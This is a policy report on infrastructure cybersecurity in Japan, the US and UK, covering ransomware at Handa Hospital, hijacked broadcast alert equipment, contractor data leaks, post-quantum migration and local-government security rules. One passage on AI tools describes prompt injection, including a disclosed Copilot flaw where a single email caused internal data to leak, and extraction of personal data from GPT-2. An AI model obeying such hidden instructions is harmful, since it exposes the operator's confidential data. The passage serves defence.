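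In October 2021, ransomware encrypted the patient records and backups at Handa Hospital, run by the small town of Tsurugi. Staff wrote records on paper, the hospital turned away most new patients, and normal service did not resume until 4 January 2022.

The land ministry told operators in May 2026 to write continuity plans for cyberattacks as well as disasters, to store backups separately and to test whether they can restore them. A backup kept offline is the most important of these protections, because an intruder cannot reach it with a stolen password.

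Japanese authorities' most sensitive systems have a better record than the hospital. MIC's working group knew of no outside attack that had caused a long outage in these systems since the authorities adopted their current network design, which separates the systems from the internet. This is some evidence that separation works, but it predates attackers' widespread access to the tools of autumn 2026.

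### Do the plans work?

In MIC's survey of October 2025, 90.4% of local authorities said they protected their servers against power cuts or earthquakes, but only 44.3% said they held drills for security incidents. They can practise with CYDER, an exercise run by the research institute NICT, in which staff handle an attack on a simulated office network from detection to restoration. J-LIS, which runs shared computer systems for local authorities, offers another exercise for incident response teams. Neither organisation appears to publish how long participants took to restore a service, or how many failed.

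On 25 June 2023, a fault in the system BT uses to answer Britain's emergency calls caused nearly 14,000 call attempts to fail. BT's first attempt to switch to its standby system also failed. Ofcom found that the instructions were poorly documented and that staff were unfamiliar with the process, and it fined BT £17.5 million. A rehearsal would probably have exposed both problems at very little cost.

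The Australian guide recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together, because testing one system alone may not reveal how it depends on the others. This is the most convincing test but also the riskiest, since a hidden dependency could cause a real outage. An operator can first talk through the scenario, then isolate one site at night, and test the whole network only after fixing the problems it finds. After each isolation test, it should compare the recovery time with the targets in its plan.

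## Protecting broadcasters from interruption and takeover

A recovery target measures how long a service is down, so it does not cover an attack that leaves a broadcaster on the air but changes what it transmits.

### From studio to receiver

A programme begins in a studio or arrives from another station. Master control arranges programmes, advertisements and emergency captions into one continuous signal. A transmission link carries the signal to the transmitter, which may be many kilometres away, and the transmitter sends it to radios and televisions.

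Stations used to connect these stages with their own cables, leased lines or microwave links, which an attacker abroad could not easily reach. Many small stations now send their sound to the transmitter over the internet because it is cheaper, and their engineers adjust equipment from home. *FCC Adopts New EAS Cybersecurity Rules*, a notice from American broadcast engineers about new federal rules on emergency alerts, lists devices that may be online, including automation systems, sound processors, transmission links, transmitters and the encoders that send song titles to car radios.

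If an attacker inserts content after master control, station staff may not notice, because the studio's own feed still carries the right programme. Somebody therefore also has to listen to the signal the audience receives over the air.

The Tokyo stations that lead Japan's commercial networks are likely to replace their master control systems between about 2028 and 2030. *「ICTサイバーセキュリティ政策の中期重点方針」に基づく取組状況* (2025), a set of slides from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), describes three ways to save money: merging several stations' master control, moving it to standard internet technology, and running it in the cloud. Merging is most realistic within a network, because its stations already exchange programmes and use similar equipment. A company outside broadcasting could run the shared centre, but MIC wants broadcasters to understand and control the risks themselves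 and not leave emergencies to a cloud provider.

Suppose 20 stations each have a 2% chance (an invented figure) a year of a break-in that stops their master control. The group would average 0.4 station outages a year. Moving master control to a shared centre with better security might cut the chance to 0.5% and the average to 0.1 outages (20 × 0.005), but one break-in would then take all 20 stations off the air at once. The stations would need a way to keep transmitting without the centre, such as a local studio that can feed the transmitter directly.

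### Off the air, or in someone else's hands

On the evening of 8 April 2015, attackers took 12 channels of TV5Monde, a French international broadcaster, off the air. They had entered its network in January and spent weeks learning how it worked before they damaged the equipment that prepares programmes for transmission. They also posted Islamic State propaganda on the broadcaster's social media accounts, although investigators later suspected a Russian group. Technicians were in the building because TV5Monde had launched a new channel that day, and one of them disconnected a machine the attackers were using. TV5Monde estimated its first-year costs at about €5 million.

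In recent attacks on American broadcasters, the stations stayed on the air. *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes attackers who took over badly secured equipment and played emergency alert tones, promotional material and a song with racial slurs. In November 2025 the targets included a sports station in Houston and the backup sound feed of a public radio station in Richmond, Virginia. The FCC reports that successful attacks continued into 2026, but its order does not name a station attacked that year.

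Interrupting a broadcast is usually less dangerous than taking it over, because people notice silence at once and most can switch to another channel. A false instruction can send people towards a flood, and they have little reason to doubt it if it comes from the station they always turn to in a storm. An interruption may be worse if only one station is still working after an earthquake.

People are more likely to act on a false alert if it is plausible. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) recalls an alert from more than a decade ago that told television viewers in several states that the dead were "rising from their graves". Few people can have believed it for long. In January 2018, however, a state employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile. Many people took shelter, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. False alerts may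 also lead people to ignore a real one later.

Nobody has shown that a frontier model played a part in any of these attacks. The TV5Monde attack happened years before such models existed, and the FCC blames the American hijacks on weak passwords, missing patches and equipment exposed to the internet. Attackers don't need AI to log in with a factory password. But the TV5Monde attackers took about 11 weeks to get from break-in to sabotage, and a frontier model could probably help attackers learn an unfamiliar network faster. A cheap automated tool could also try to break into every small station in a country.

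### What Japan requires

Japan's Broadcasting Act requires broadcasters to keep their equipment up to technical standards set by MIC. The standards are meant to prevent breakdowns from seriously disrupting broadcasts and to ensure adequate broadcast quality. MIC's slides list 13 items, including backup equipment, fault detection and protection against power cuts, earthquakes, lightning and cosmic rays. MIC added cybersecurity in 2020 and further measures for internet-based equipment in 2024. The cybersecurity item also covers the systems that staff use to operate or maintain broadcasting equipment, so a station has to protect engineers' remote access as well as the transmitter.

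These standards are binding, unlike the government's notice of May 2026, but their cybersecurity item only requires "necessary" measures against serious disruption. That requirement fits an attack like the one on TV5Monde well. A takeover surely disrupts broadcasting too, but the fit is less clear because the Act's first aim concerns equipment that breaks down, and hijacked equipment may still be working perfectly.

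The reporting duty has a similar gap. Broadcasters must report without delay, and explain the cause, when their equipment causes a stoppage or another serious accident as defined by ministerial ordinance. The usual threshold is 15 minutes off the air for a main transmitter and two hours for a relay, so a false evacuation order that lasts 30 seconds might not count. Act No. 42 should cover such an attack if it compromises a registered computer, but only at the six designated broadcasters (NHK and the five main commercial stations in Tokyo). MIC could close the gap by requiring broadcasters to report any unauthorised broadcast, however short.

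NHK runs its own national network and has special duties in disasters. The Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association can pass on requests like those the minister made on 21 May, but its members are about 200 separate companies that run their own equipment.

### What the United States requires

The American Emergency Alert System (EAS) lets the president and thousands of federal, state and local bodies send warnings over radio and television. Because outsiders can lawfully interrupt a station this way, its equipment has to distinguish real alerts from false ones.

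Stations receive alerts over the internet from a federal system, and they also pick up and repeat coded tones from one another. The FCC has kept the older station-to-station relay because it still works when the internet fails, but some stations could pass a false alert to others. Alerts can also reach the wrong stations without an attack. Langan (2026) reports in *Station Logs Catch Alaska EAS Test* that on 7 October several stations outside Alaska received a test intended only for that state.

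The FCC adopted security rules for the Emergency Alert System (EAS) on 25 June 2026, and they took effect on 29 September. Coats (2026), in *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio*, calls them the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the system. Stations must replace factory passwords before they use equipment on the air. New passwords need at least 15 characters and may not contain dictionary words or be reused elsewhere, though a station can use another login method if it is secure enough. Stations must also test and install security patches promptly, and use a firewall or similar barrier to limit remote access.

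The rules cover alert equipment, transmission links and remotely managed devices that feed the programme. In September the FCC answered questions from stations and narrowed the range of equipment the password rule covers, according to *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes* (Hormell, 2026).

The FCC first tried advice, urging stations in April 2020, August 2022 and November 2025 to secure their equipment. In a national test in 2023, about 23% of alert units had outdated software or no longer received regular updates. Separately, 730 servers were found to show the login page of one type of alert device to anyone on the internet. These findings are some of the clearest evidence that advice was not enough.

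The new rules are still much narrower than the FCC's 2022 proposal, which would have required stations to write cybersecurity plans, certify them every year and report break-ins. The FCC dropped the planning requirement because of its cost, and put off the reporting requirement because CISA was preparing its own. Stations already have to report false alerts they send, but a break-in that engineers stop before a false alert goes out may go unreported.

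A digital signature on an alert sent over the internet can show who sent it and that nobody has changed it. Passwords and firewalls don't provide this proof. Stations must reject an alert with an invalid signature but may still broadcast one with no signature. The FCC wants to end this exception. The change should be manageable, because only 23 of 20,682 participants in the 2023 test reported a problem with the signature.

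Signatures are harder to add to the coded tones, which carry very little data. According to a 2018 advisory report that the FCC cites, a signature could add 8.6 seconds to an alert. If four stations in a chain each added that time, the total delay would be about 34 seconds. Equipment would also need current certificates from the internet, which may be down in a disaster.

The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2026) contains the signature proposal. Comments closed on 29 September, and the FCC does not appear to have decided yet. *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (Langan, 2026) reports that stations relayed a national test smoothly on 17 November. Such a test does not show whether equipment would stop a false alert.

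### Small stations

The FCC estimates that the new rules will cost at most $26 million a year. It assumes 10 hours of a manager's time at each of 25,800 stations and other providers, or about $1,015 each. The estimate includes no separate amount for buying a firewall or hiring someone to set it up.

Many small stations belong to charities, churches or municipalities, and some told the FCC that they had almost no money for IT support. The FCC refused to exempt them, because poorly protected stations attract attackers and can pass false alerts to other stations. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) wanted the FCC to contact stations that lagged behind, but the FCC considered this impractical with thousands of them. NAB (2026) nevertheless welcomed the final rules as "reasonable safeguards".

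On 1 September, NAB and an alliance of state associations offered stations free online training. The announcement, *NASBA, NAB to host FCC EAS cybersecurity webinar Sept. 1* (2026), warned that compliance could be "complex and costly" for some. NAB also wants stations to be able to replace dedicated alert boxes with software, which engineers could patch remotely without taking a device offline. *State Broadcasters Want the FCC to Ease Into Software-Based EAS* (Langan, 2026) reports that associations from 49 states support this if it remains voluntary.

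Japanese broadcasters get similar help. *ICTサイバーセキュリティ政策の中期重点方針* (2024), the medium-term security plan of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), describes a broadcasting group within ICT-ISAC that has written a guideline on attacks against broadcasting equipment and distributes training materials. Japan Cable Laboratories, an industry body, trains technicians and sends them security information, partly to help small and medium-sized cable companies.

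Guidelines and courses help stations that have staff with time to use them. A station with one part-time engineer may need someone to visit and configure its firewall. If each visit took a day, one travelling engineer could visit about 200 stations a year, roughly the number that belong to Japan's commercial broadcasters' association.

### Security rules and editorial control

Broadcasters have reason to be wary of government involvement in their systems, because the authorities that write the security rules have also raised the possibility of penalties over programme content. In Japan, MIC licenses broadcasters, and the Broadcasting Act requires their programmes to be politically fair. In February 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then MIC's minister and now prime minister, told parliament that the government could in principle order a broadcaster off the air if it repeatedly broke that rule. In September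 2025 Carr suggested that American stations could face FCC action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and the ABC network suspended his show for several days.

Limiting those rules to equipment removes most of the danger. An inspector can check whether a transmitter's login page is open to the internet without knowing what the station broadcasts. The Broadcasting Act also forbids interference with programmes except under powers set out in law, and the equipment standards contain no such power. A duty to prevent "false" broadcasts in the name of security, however, would require an official to judge their content.

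Precise rules also matter more in broadcasting than in other sectors, even if they go out of date sooner. MIC can interpret a requirement for "necessary" measures more strictly for a station it dislikes, but a 15-character minimum for passwords is the same for every station. MIC could reduce the risk of unequal treatment by publishing the criteria its inspectors use.

Rules about equipment can still expose journalists. After a break-in, investigators may want to copy newsroom computers, which could identify a confidential source. The Japanese government may keep IP addresses and times when it analyses internet traffic, and these could also be enough to show who contacted a reporter. Broadcasters can limit the exposure by separating newsroom systems from transmission systems, which also makes it harder for an intruder to move between them.

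The broadcaster should decide when to take a hijacked station off the air, because officials with that power could also use it to silence a station whose programmes they disliked. The broadcaster's continuity plan should name the person on duty who can cut the transmission link at any hour.

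## Preventing leaks of personal data and communications

An operator cannot undo a data theft the way it can restore an interrupted service. It may not learn of the theft until someone offers the data for sale.

### What can leak

| Information | People at risk | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber records, such as names, addresses and SIM details | Customers | Fraudsters take over a phone number and receive its login codes |
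| Call records: who contacted whom, when and from where | People whose contacts or movements are sensitive | Spies identify a journalist's source, or a stalker learns where someone lives |
| Content of calls and messages | Everyone in the conversation, including other companies' customers | Blackmail, espionage |
| Residents' tax, welfare and identity records | Residents, who cannot switch to another town hall without moving | Fraud, exposure of debts, danger to people hiding from a violent partner |
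| Lists of unrepaired flaws, network diagrams | The operator and everyone who depends on it | Attackers no longer have to search for a way in |

Some harm from leaks is easier to undo than the rest. A phone company can replace a SIM card, and Japan lets residents change their 12-digit identity number if a leak could lead to its misuse, but people can't change their call history. A leaked list of security flaws loses most of its value to attackers once the operator has fixed them, so the operator should do that before almost anything else.

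### Three networks in one town hall

In 2015 attackers used malicious emails to steal the Japan Pension Service's data on about 1.25 million people. The government then had local authorities divide their networks into three parts, according to MIC slides from June 2026.

The most protected part of the network contains the systems that use residents' identity numbers, such as the resident register and tax files. It has no internet connection, and the settings on its terminals prevent staff from taking data out. If a clerk in another department opens an infected attachment, the malware has no direct path to the tax files.

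Another part handles internal administration and connects to LGWAN, a closed network that local authorities and ministries use to exchange official information. An attacker on the internet cannot connect to it directly, and malware inside it could not easily send stolen files out.

The third part handles public websites and outside email. Each prefecture runs a shared "security cloud" that filters and monitors the internet traffic of all its municipalities. In the 2023 financial year, one prefecture's cloud deleted 6,988 infected attachments a month and marked 3.47 million emails as spam. All 47 prefectures told MIC that their clouds work, and local authorities reported no serious incidents from cyberattacks in the 2024 and 2025 financial years. However, the prefectures were judging systems they run themselves, and counts of blocked attacks leave out any that went undetected.

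The separation makes ordinary work slower. When a resident emails a form to a clerk on the LGWAN side, software first has to remove anything in the file that could run as a program, which may also damage the form. A clerk who needs an online service may have to switch to another computer or a virtual screen. Staff also carry data between the parts on USB sticks, which can get lost or spread malware from one part to another. In January 2026 MIC was studying how to transfer data without USB sticks.

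Some authorities have moved staff computers and some of their work systems to the internet-facing part of their networks. This makes cloud services easier to use, but the authority must monitor each computer more closely. The cabinet decided in June 2023 to rethink the whole design. Trials were still under way in April 2026, according to MIC's working group on local government security. The group postponed detailed rules on the separation until the government chooses a direction.

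The land ministry warned operators in May that a closed network is not necessarily safe, and the ransomware attack on Handa Hospital shows why. People had treated the hospital's network as closed, but a device that suppliers used for remote maintenance connected it to the internet. The device was unpatched, and the ransomware probably got in through it.

J-LIS, which runs LGWAN, distributes patches inside the closed network, so isolated computers can get them without going online. Encrypting stored files would limit the damage if an intruder copied them, but only a quarter of local authorities encrypt their confidential data.

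### Leaks through contractors

The three-part separation does not protect copies of data that a town has given to others. In June 2022, a man working for a contractor to Amagasaki city went out drinking and lost a USB stick that held data on all of the city's roughly 460,000 residents. He later found the stick, and the city saw no sign that anyone had read the data. In May 2024, ransomware hit Iseto, a printing company that prepared official mail for many local authorities. The attackers stole residents' data, some of which Iseto should have deleted when the work ended.

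MIC's working group reports many leaks through hacked contractors, misdirected emails and lost storage devices. It partly blames local authorities for supervising their contractors poorly.

The risk of a leak depends on how many contractors hold the data as well as how well each one protects it. Suppose 40 companies hold a city's data and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking it (invented figures). If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With only 20 companies, the chance falls to about 18%.

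On 31 July 2026 MIC issued a procurement guide with model selection criteria and contract specifications. Its strictest procedure applies to equipment that handles information of "confidentiality class 2 or above". Class 2 covers information that a local authority does not intend to publish straight away, so the procedure applies to residents' records and much routine paperwork.

Under this procedure, a company that wants to bid starts by giving the city a list of the equipment it would supply. If the city has doubts about an item, they look for a replacement or a way to reduce the risk. The company then signs a letter confirming that its equipment and services meet the security requirements in the specification, and the city replies with a letter of acceptance. If the city doesn't reply within an agreed period, the company can treat its letter as accepted, so a town with one IT employee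 could accept a supplier's assurances just by missing the deadline.

Products should normally be listed in one of three government schemes: a security label for connected devices, a register of assessed cloud services, or a catalogue of software. If a product is not listed, its supplier must show that it controls who can enter its development and production sites, checks for unauthorised changes, and would help trace any that occur. The city should also consider whether foreign law or outside instructions could lead the supplier or its majority owner to tamper with the equipment or steal data.

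These checks are aimed at sabotage and spying, so a Japanese printing company that forgets to delete old files might pass all of them. The Digital Agency's 2025 collection of good practice uses "supply-chain risk" more broadly, to cover business partners and services as well as software. MIC's model specification requires suppliers to follow its general security guideline. The city could catch ordinary carelessness this way, but only if it checks that suppliers comply. Bidders have to verify their own claims only as far as they can.

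The guide is advice, but at least one city, Osaki in Miyagi prefecture, has adopted nearly the same criteria in a request to suppliers. An ordinance that takes effect on 1 July 2027 will make appropriate procurement and outsourcing a legal duty. In its notice about the ordinance, MIC interprets this duty as including not using a cloud service if a foreign law enforcement agency could force it to disclose data without due process. Existing systems and contracts already under way are exempt, so a five-year contract that starts in June 2027 could run until 2032 under the old rules, although MIC asks authorities to do what they can sooner.

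Simpler measures would probably prevent more leaks like those involving Amagasaki and Iseto. A city can send a printing company only the names and addresses needed for the job, forbid subcontracting without permission, and ask for proof that the company has deleted the data. In its slides, the land ministry recommends writing security requirements into contracts and auditing whether contractors meet them.

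### Leaks through AI tools

An AI tool that an operator buys for defence may also have access to confidential data. The NCO warned in a footnote to its May notice that operators using high-performance AI must manage the risks of leakage and of unintended use of their data for training, but it did not explain how. Operators can combine contract terms, isolated systems and limits on the data they give the tool.

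A model trained on confidential data may later repeat it. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. An operator's contract with an AI supplier should therefore prohibit training on the operator's data. It should also state how long the supplier keeps prompts and answers, which of the supplier's employees and subcontractors may read them, in which country they are stored, and how soon the supplier must report a breach.

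Even if a contract requires a developer to delete data, a court can order the developer to keep it. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve user conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. The order did not affect business customers whose agreements required OpenAI to store nothing, so "no retention" is a safer term than "prompt deletion". Operators may find it hard to get a no-retention term for the strongest cyber models, because developers need records to notice misuse.

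An operator can instead run a model on its own computers, with no outside connection. This also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the tool will read. Security tools are obvious targets because they read attackers' emails and the traces attackers leave in server logs. In June 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a single email trigger a leak of internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Hidden instructions can still mislead an isolated model, but it can't send data outside. The operator needs its own hardware for this and usually has to use a weaker model.

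Limiting the personal data an AI tool receives is a cheaper way to reduce the risk of leaks. A tool that looks for flaws in billing software needs the code but not the customers' bills, and one that examines suspicious logins can work with random codes in place of names. Call records are harder to disguise. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that knowing four times and places was enough to single out 95% of people in 15 months of location data from 1.5 million mobile phone users. A telecom company that replaces names with codes should still treat such records as personal data, and is probably better off analysing them on an isolated system.

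### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects data that an attacker intercepts in transit. Much of it begins with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's most common methods, so the US standards institute NIST has published "post-quantum" replacements based on different problems.

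AI has made the move to post-quantum cryptography more urgent. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had discovered, during tests of unreleased models, that certain cryptographic methods used to secure internet traffic are weaker than experts had believed. Because the problem is mathematical, patching individual products would not remove it. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

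The two companies did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. It is also unclear how much computing power an attack would take. The recommended remedy suggests that the problem lies in public-key methods, but neither company confirmed this. Britain's NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and confirmed that it concerns algorithms now in use. He would not say whether it involves quantum computers.

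Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details put nobody at risk.

Some early coverage mixed up two discoveries. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked a 2 December warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to Anthropic's research on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards. The joint statement calls that research unrelated. The research still matters for planning. Anthropic found no practical way to break the two standards but became "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run, so an operator that moves to them may one day have to move again.

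Telecom operators use public-key cryptography to protect engineers' connections to equipment, to verify software updates and, in 5G networks, to hide a phone's permanent identity from eavesdroppers. They also carry other people's encrypted traffic. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*. They can store what they collect and wait for a way to read it. A standard rule of thumb, proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, is that an operator is too late if:

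years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until attackers can break the encryption

Suppose messages must stay secret for five years, migrating to new encryption takes four years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in seven (these figures are invented). Messages sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year nine, so attackers could read the last two years of traffic sent under the old encryption while it was still sensitive. Migrating in two years would avoid this. The December findings may have shortened the time until attackers can break some encryption, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

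The NSA wants organisations to list where they use public-key algorithms, move web connections to TLS 1.3, the current security protocol, and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. Its advice is for American national security systems, but a telecom company could follow the same steps. A phone company cannot complete the change alone, because handsets, SIM cards and other companies' networks must also support the new methods. It can start with the links between its own sites and with new equipment, since a base station bought today may stay in service for ten years.

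Governments and companies disagree somewhat about how fast to migrate. An executive order has moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed faster migration in a joint statement published by Anthropic on 2 December, but they set no common deadline. None of them is a traditional telecom operator. Richard Horne of the NCSC wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advises a "measured approach" for most others. A rushed change could cut off customers, so telecom operators need both speed and careful testing. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), the NCSC advises organisations to keep pace with faster changes in cryptography, which for an operator means buying equipment whose algorithms it can replace again.

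### Telling regulators and victims

Many countries require organisations to report leaks of personal data. The table compares Japan's general rules, in force since 2022, with Britain's.

| | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| When to tell the privacy regulator | Suspected attack, sensitive data, risk of financial loss, or more than 1,000 people affected (100 for public bodies) | Unless a risk to people is unlikely |
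| First report | Promptly, which the regulator takes to mean within three to five days | Within 72 hours where feasible |
| Full report | Within 30 days, or 60 after a suspected attack | In stages, without undue delay |
| Telling the people affected | Promptly, depending on the circumstances | Without undue delay if the risk to them is high |

Japanese telecom companies must also tell MIC promptly if they leak communications protected by the secrecy rule, and send details within 30 days.

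Both countries relax these duties for data that is strongly encrypted. This made sense when organisations could expect the encryption to last. If researchers later find a weakness, a thief could read files whose owners never learned of the theft. Organisations should therefore record which algorithm protected the stolen data, so that they can warn people if it fails.

Notifying people of a leak helps only if they can act on it. They can change a leaked password, but can do very little about a leaked call history. Victims may also need help that the company cannot supply. When SIM data on about 23 million customers leaked from the South Korean operator SK Telecom in April 2025, the company offered them all free replacement SIM cards but had only about a million in stock.

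The best-known evidence comes from the United States, where states adopted notification laws at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared reports of identity theft across states from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. Some of this reduction may have come from companies protecting data better to avoid the embarrassment of sending notices, rather than from the notices themselves. The study also covers only identity theft, in a period when thieves had much less software to help them sort through stolen records. A thief with an AI model could search millions of records for promising victims within hours, long before a first report is due in either country.

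The surge of reports to Japan's privacy regulator in October shows that many organisations report leaks, but not whether the people affected lost less money as a result. Faster notice would probably help most when SIM data, passwords or bank details leak, because customers or their banks can still block the fraud. Telling people about such a leak within a day, even before the organisation knows its full extent, is likely to do more good than giving them a complete account two months later.

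## Bringing local authorities up to a common standard

A local authority can't warn residents about a leak it hasn't noticed. In October 2025, fewer than half of Japan's local authorities regularly checked the access logs of systems holding non-public information for signs of a break-in, according to survey figures that MIC's working group on local government security published in April 2026.

| Measure | Share of local authorities |
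|---|---|
| Has a written security policy | 98.9% |
| Has appointed a chief information security officer | 95.8% |
| Controls who enters the server room | 95.3% |
| Trains staff in information security | 90.7% |
| Has an incident response team | 77.5% |
| Collects access logs and checks them regularly | 49.0% |
| Holds incident drills | 44.3% |
| Protects staff computers against unknown malware | 43.6% |
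| Has tested for vulnerabilities in the past three years | 20.2% |
| Has had an audit by an outside organisation | 19.7% |
| Has rules for choosing secure equipment | 11.6% |

Nearly every authority has completed one-off tasks, such as writing a policy or putting a lock on a door, but far fewer do the work that needs skilled people all year round. Japan has about 1,788 local authorities, according to *公共DXナビ* (2026), a newsletter from SPIRAL Inc., which sells them digital services. If the survey percentages hold for all of them, more than 1,400 had not tested their systems for vulnerabilities in three years.

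When MIC also asked the authorities what they found difficult, the most common answer was a shortage of staff (71.2%). This was followed by trouble handing work over when IT staff move to another department (65.0%), the cost of security products (61.6%), a lack of skills (61.5%) and the cost of outside audits and training (52.3%). Three of these five problems concern staff, and a grant for new equipment would not solve them. At a hearing in July 2026, MIC officials recalled that the town of Saka, in Hiroshima Prefecture, had spoken to the working group on behalf of towns and villages. Saka said that small town halls struggle to recruit anyone, and that the staff they have are busy putting services online, which leaves little time for security.

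The authorities assessed themselves, so the actual situation may be worse than they reported. The privacy regulator inspects some of them and tends to find more problems in the small ones.

Known damage has been less than the survey would suggest. The working group knew of no outside attack that had caused a long outage or a large leak from core systems since the authorities separated their networks. This is better evidence about outages, which everybody notices, than about leaks, because an authority that never reads its logs could miss a data theft.

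### From advice to legal duty

Until 2024 the Local Autonomy Act, the basic law on Japanese local government, contained nothing about information systems. The Basic Act on Cybersecurity gave local authorities a general responsibility for cybersecurity, and MIC published a guideline as "technical advice". Each authority decided how much of the guideline to adopt.

Parliament amended the Local Autonomy Act in June 2024. Under Article 244-5, local authorities must take the measures necessary to keep their information systems secure and protect personal data. Article 244-6 requires the assembly, the governor or mayor, and the other executive bodies each to adopt a security policy and act on it. According to MIC's slides, the duty to have a policy took effect on 1 April 2026, the same day the minister sent out guidance on how to write one.

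"Necessary measures" could mean almost anything. On 26 June 2026, MIC therefore issued an ordinance that names eight groups of measures, which apply from 1 July 2027:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Appoint responsible people and divide the work between them |
| Information | Classify it and restrict its handling accordingly |
| Physical security | Protect servers, cables, terminals and storage devices |
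| Staff | Train them, manage passwords, report incidents |
| Technology | Control access, block malware, gather news of threats |
| Operation | Monitor systems, check that staff follow the policy, respond to break-ins |
| Outsourcing and cloud services | Choose and supervise contractors properly |
| Evaluation | Carry out audits and self-checks, revise the policy |

A Japanese ministry can use this type of ordinance to spell out what a law already implies, but not to create new duties. The working group therefore kept the ordinance to basic items, most of which contain the word "appropriate". It left the details, which vary with each authority's network and change with technology, in MIC's guideline. A town that never reads its logs is probably breaking the rule on monitoring, but it could argue that its monitoring was appropriate for a town of its size.

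A body is exempt if it holds little personal data and has no direct or indirect connection to a network through which it could affect other governments' important systems. This should exempt some of the associations that towns form to run a single service together. Public safety commissions, which oversee the police, are also exempt because they have their own security rules.

The ordinance sets no fine. Under the Local Autonomy Act's general rules, the national government can demand that an authority correct an unlawful practice, and can ask a court to declare a refusal unlawful. For everyday supervision, the working group recommended regular surveys, audits by MIC or outside bodies, and feedback to each authority. It also wanted to replace the Excel forms that several ministries send out separately with an online system that fills in last year's answers. That would save time, but a busy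 clerk could easily confirm those answers without checking them.

### The objection from local self-government

Japanese local authorities are separate from the national government. Decentralisation reforms a generation ago limited ministries' power to direct them, and the state now needs a legal basis to intervene. Supporters of those reforms may ask why a ministry should decide how a local authority runs its computers.

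The working group answered mainly that an insecure town endangers others, because local authorities and ministries exchange data over shared networks and attackers look for the weakest member. It also cited Article 92 of the constitution, under which laws set the rules for how local authorities are organised and run, and the national government's responsibility for matters that need uniform treatment across the country. Finally, it cited an opinion recorded by an earlier MIC study group that if the core of self-government is deciding what to do, authorities can accept some limits on how they do it.

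The argument from shared networks is strong, and the exemption for unconnected bodies fits it well. The distinction between "what" and "how" is less convincing, because rules about how to work take up staff time. If a village's only IT employee spends two months a year on security procedures, the village may have to drop the online booking system that its residents voted for.

The working group seems to have recognized this problem. It wanted the state to give small authorities help that suits their circumstances, consult all authorities before changing the list of measures, and explain the reason for each measure. How much self-government a village loses under the ordinance will therefore depend largely on how much of the work the state takes over.

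### A shared scanner

MIC's largest contribution is a system for attack surface management (ASM), which regularly scans an organisation's internet-facing equipment for vulnerabilities. The system was not ready in the summer of 2026, so MIC asked every authority to check its own vulnerability management by the end of July. It also asked software suppliers to help. MIC does not appear to have published the results. An authority that checks itself can discover that nobody is responsible for patching, but it will probably miss a forgotten server.

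MIC officials explained at the July hearing how the shared scanner will work. A town applies to MIC and J-LIS and enters its internet domain names. Every week the system looks for servers, network devices and other equipment that an outsider could reach, including equipment the town did not know about. It checks what it finds for known flaws and wrong settings, and shows the town the results on a dashboard. If a flaw is urgent, the town asks its maintenance contractor to install the patch and reports when the work is done.

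Each town will also get a monthly report on the flaws found, the risks that patches have removed and problems at other authorities. Prefectures can view their municipalities' dashboards and offer advice. MIC will pass findings to the NCO, which already runs a similar system for ministries and will send back threat information. The NCO wants the data because there are so many local authorities.

The scanner does not repair anything, and it is slow compared with an AI-driven attack. If a flaw becomes public at a random time during the week, the next scan will be three and a half days later on average, and the contractor still has to come and fix it. Weekly scans are better suited to finding old flaws and mistakes that have gone unnoticed for months, which is still valuable because the attacks that the FBI and the NCSC described in the autumn relied on familiar weaknesses.

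Because the system scans from outside, it cannot check the closed networks where towns keep their tax files, or the printing company that holds a copy of them. It is also a new target, since a thief who broke into it could read a list of unrepaired flaws at every participating authority.

MIC planned to finish building the system by October 2026 and test it until January 2027. Each trial group combines a prefecture with some of its municipalities, partly to find out who should do what. At the hearing, one prefectural official supported the project but said prefectures do not fully know how well each municipality protects itself, and asked MIC to define the prefectures' role. After the trial, MIC will write the operating manual. According to MIC's July slides, J-LIS is due to begin full operation of the system in fiscal 2027, which starts in April 2027, or earlier if possible.

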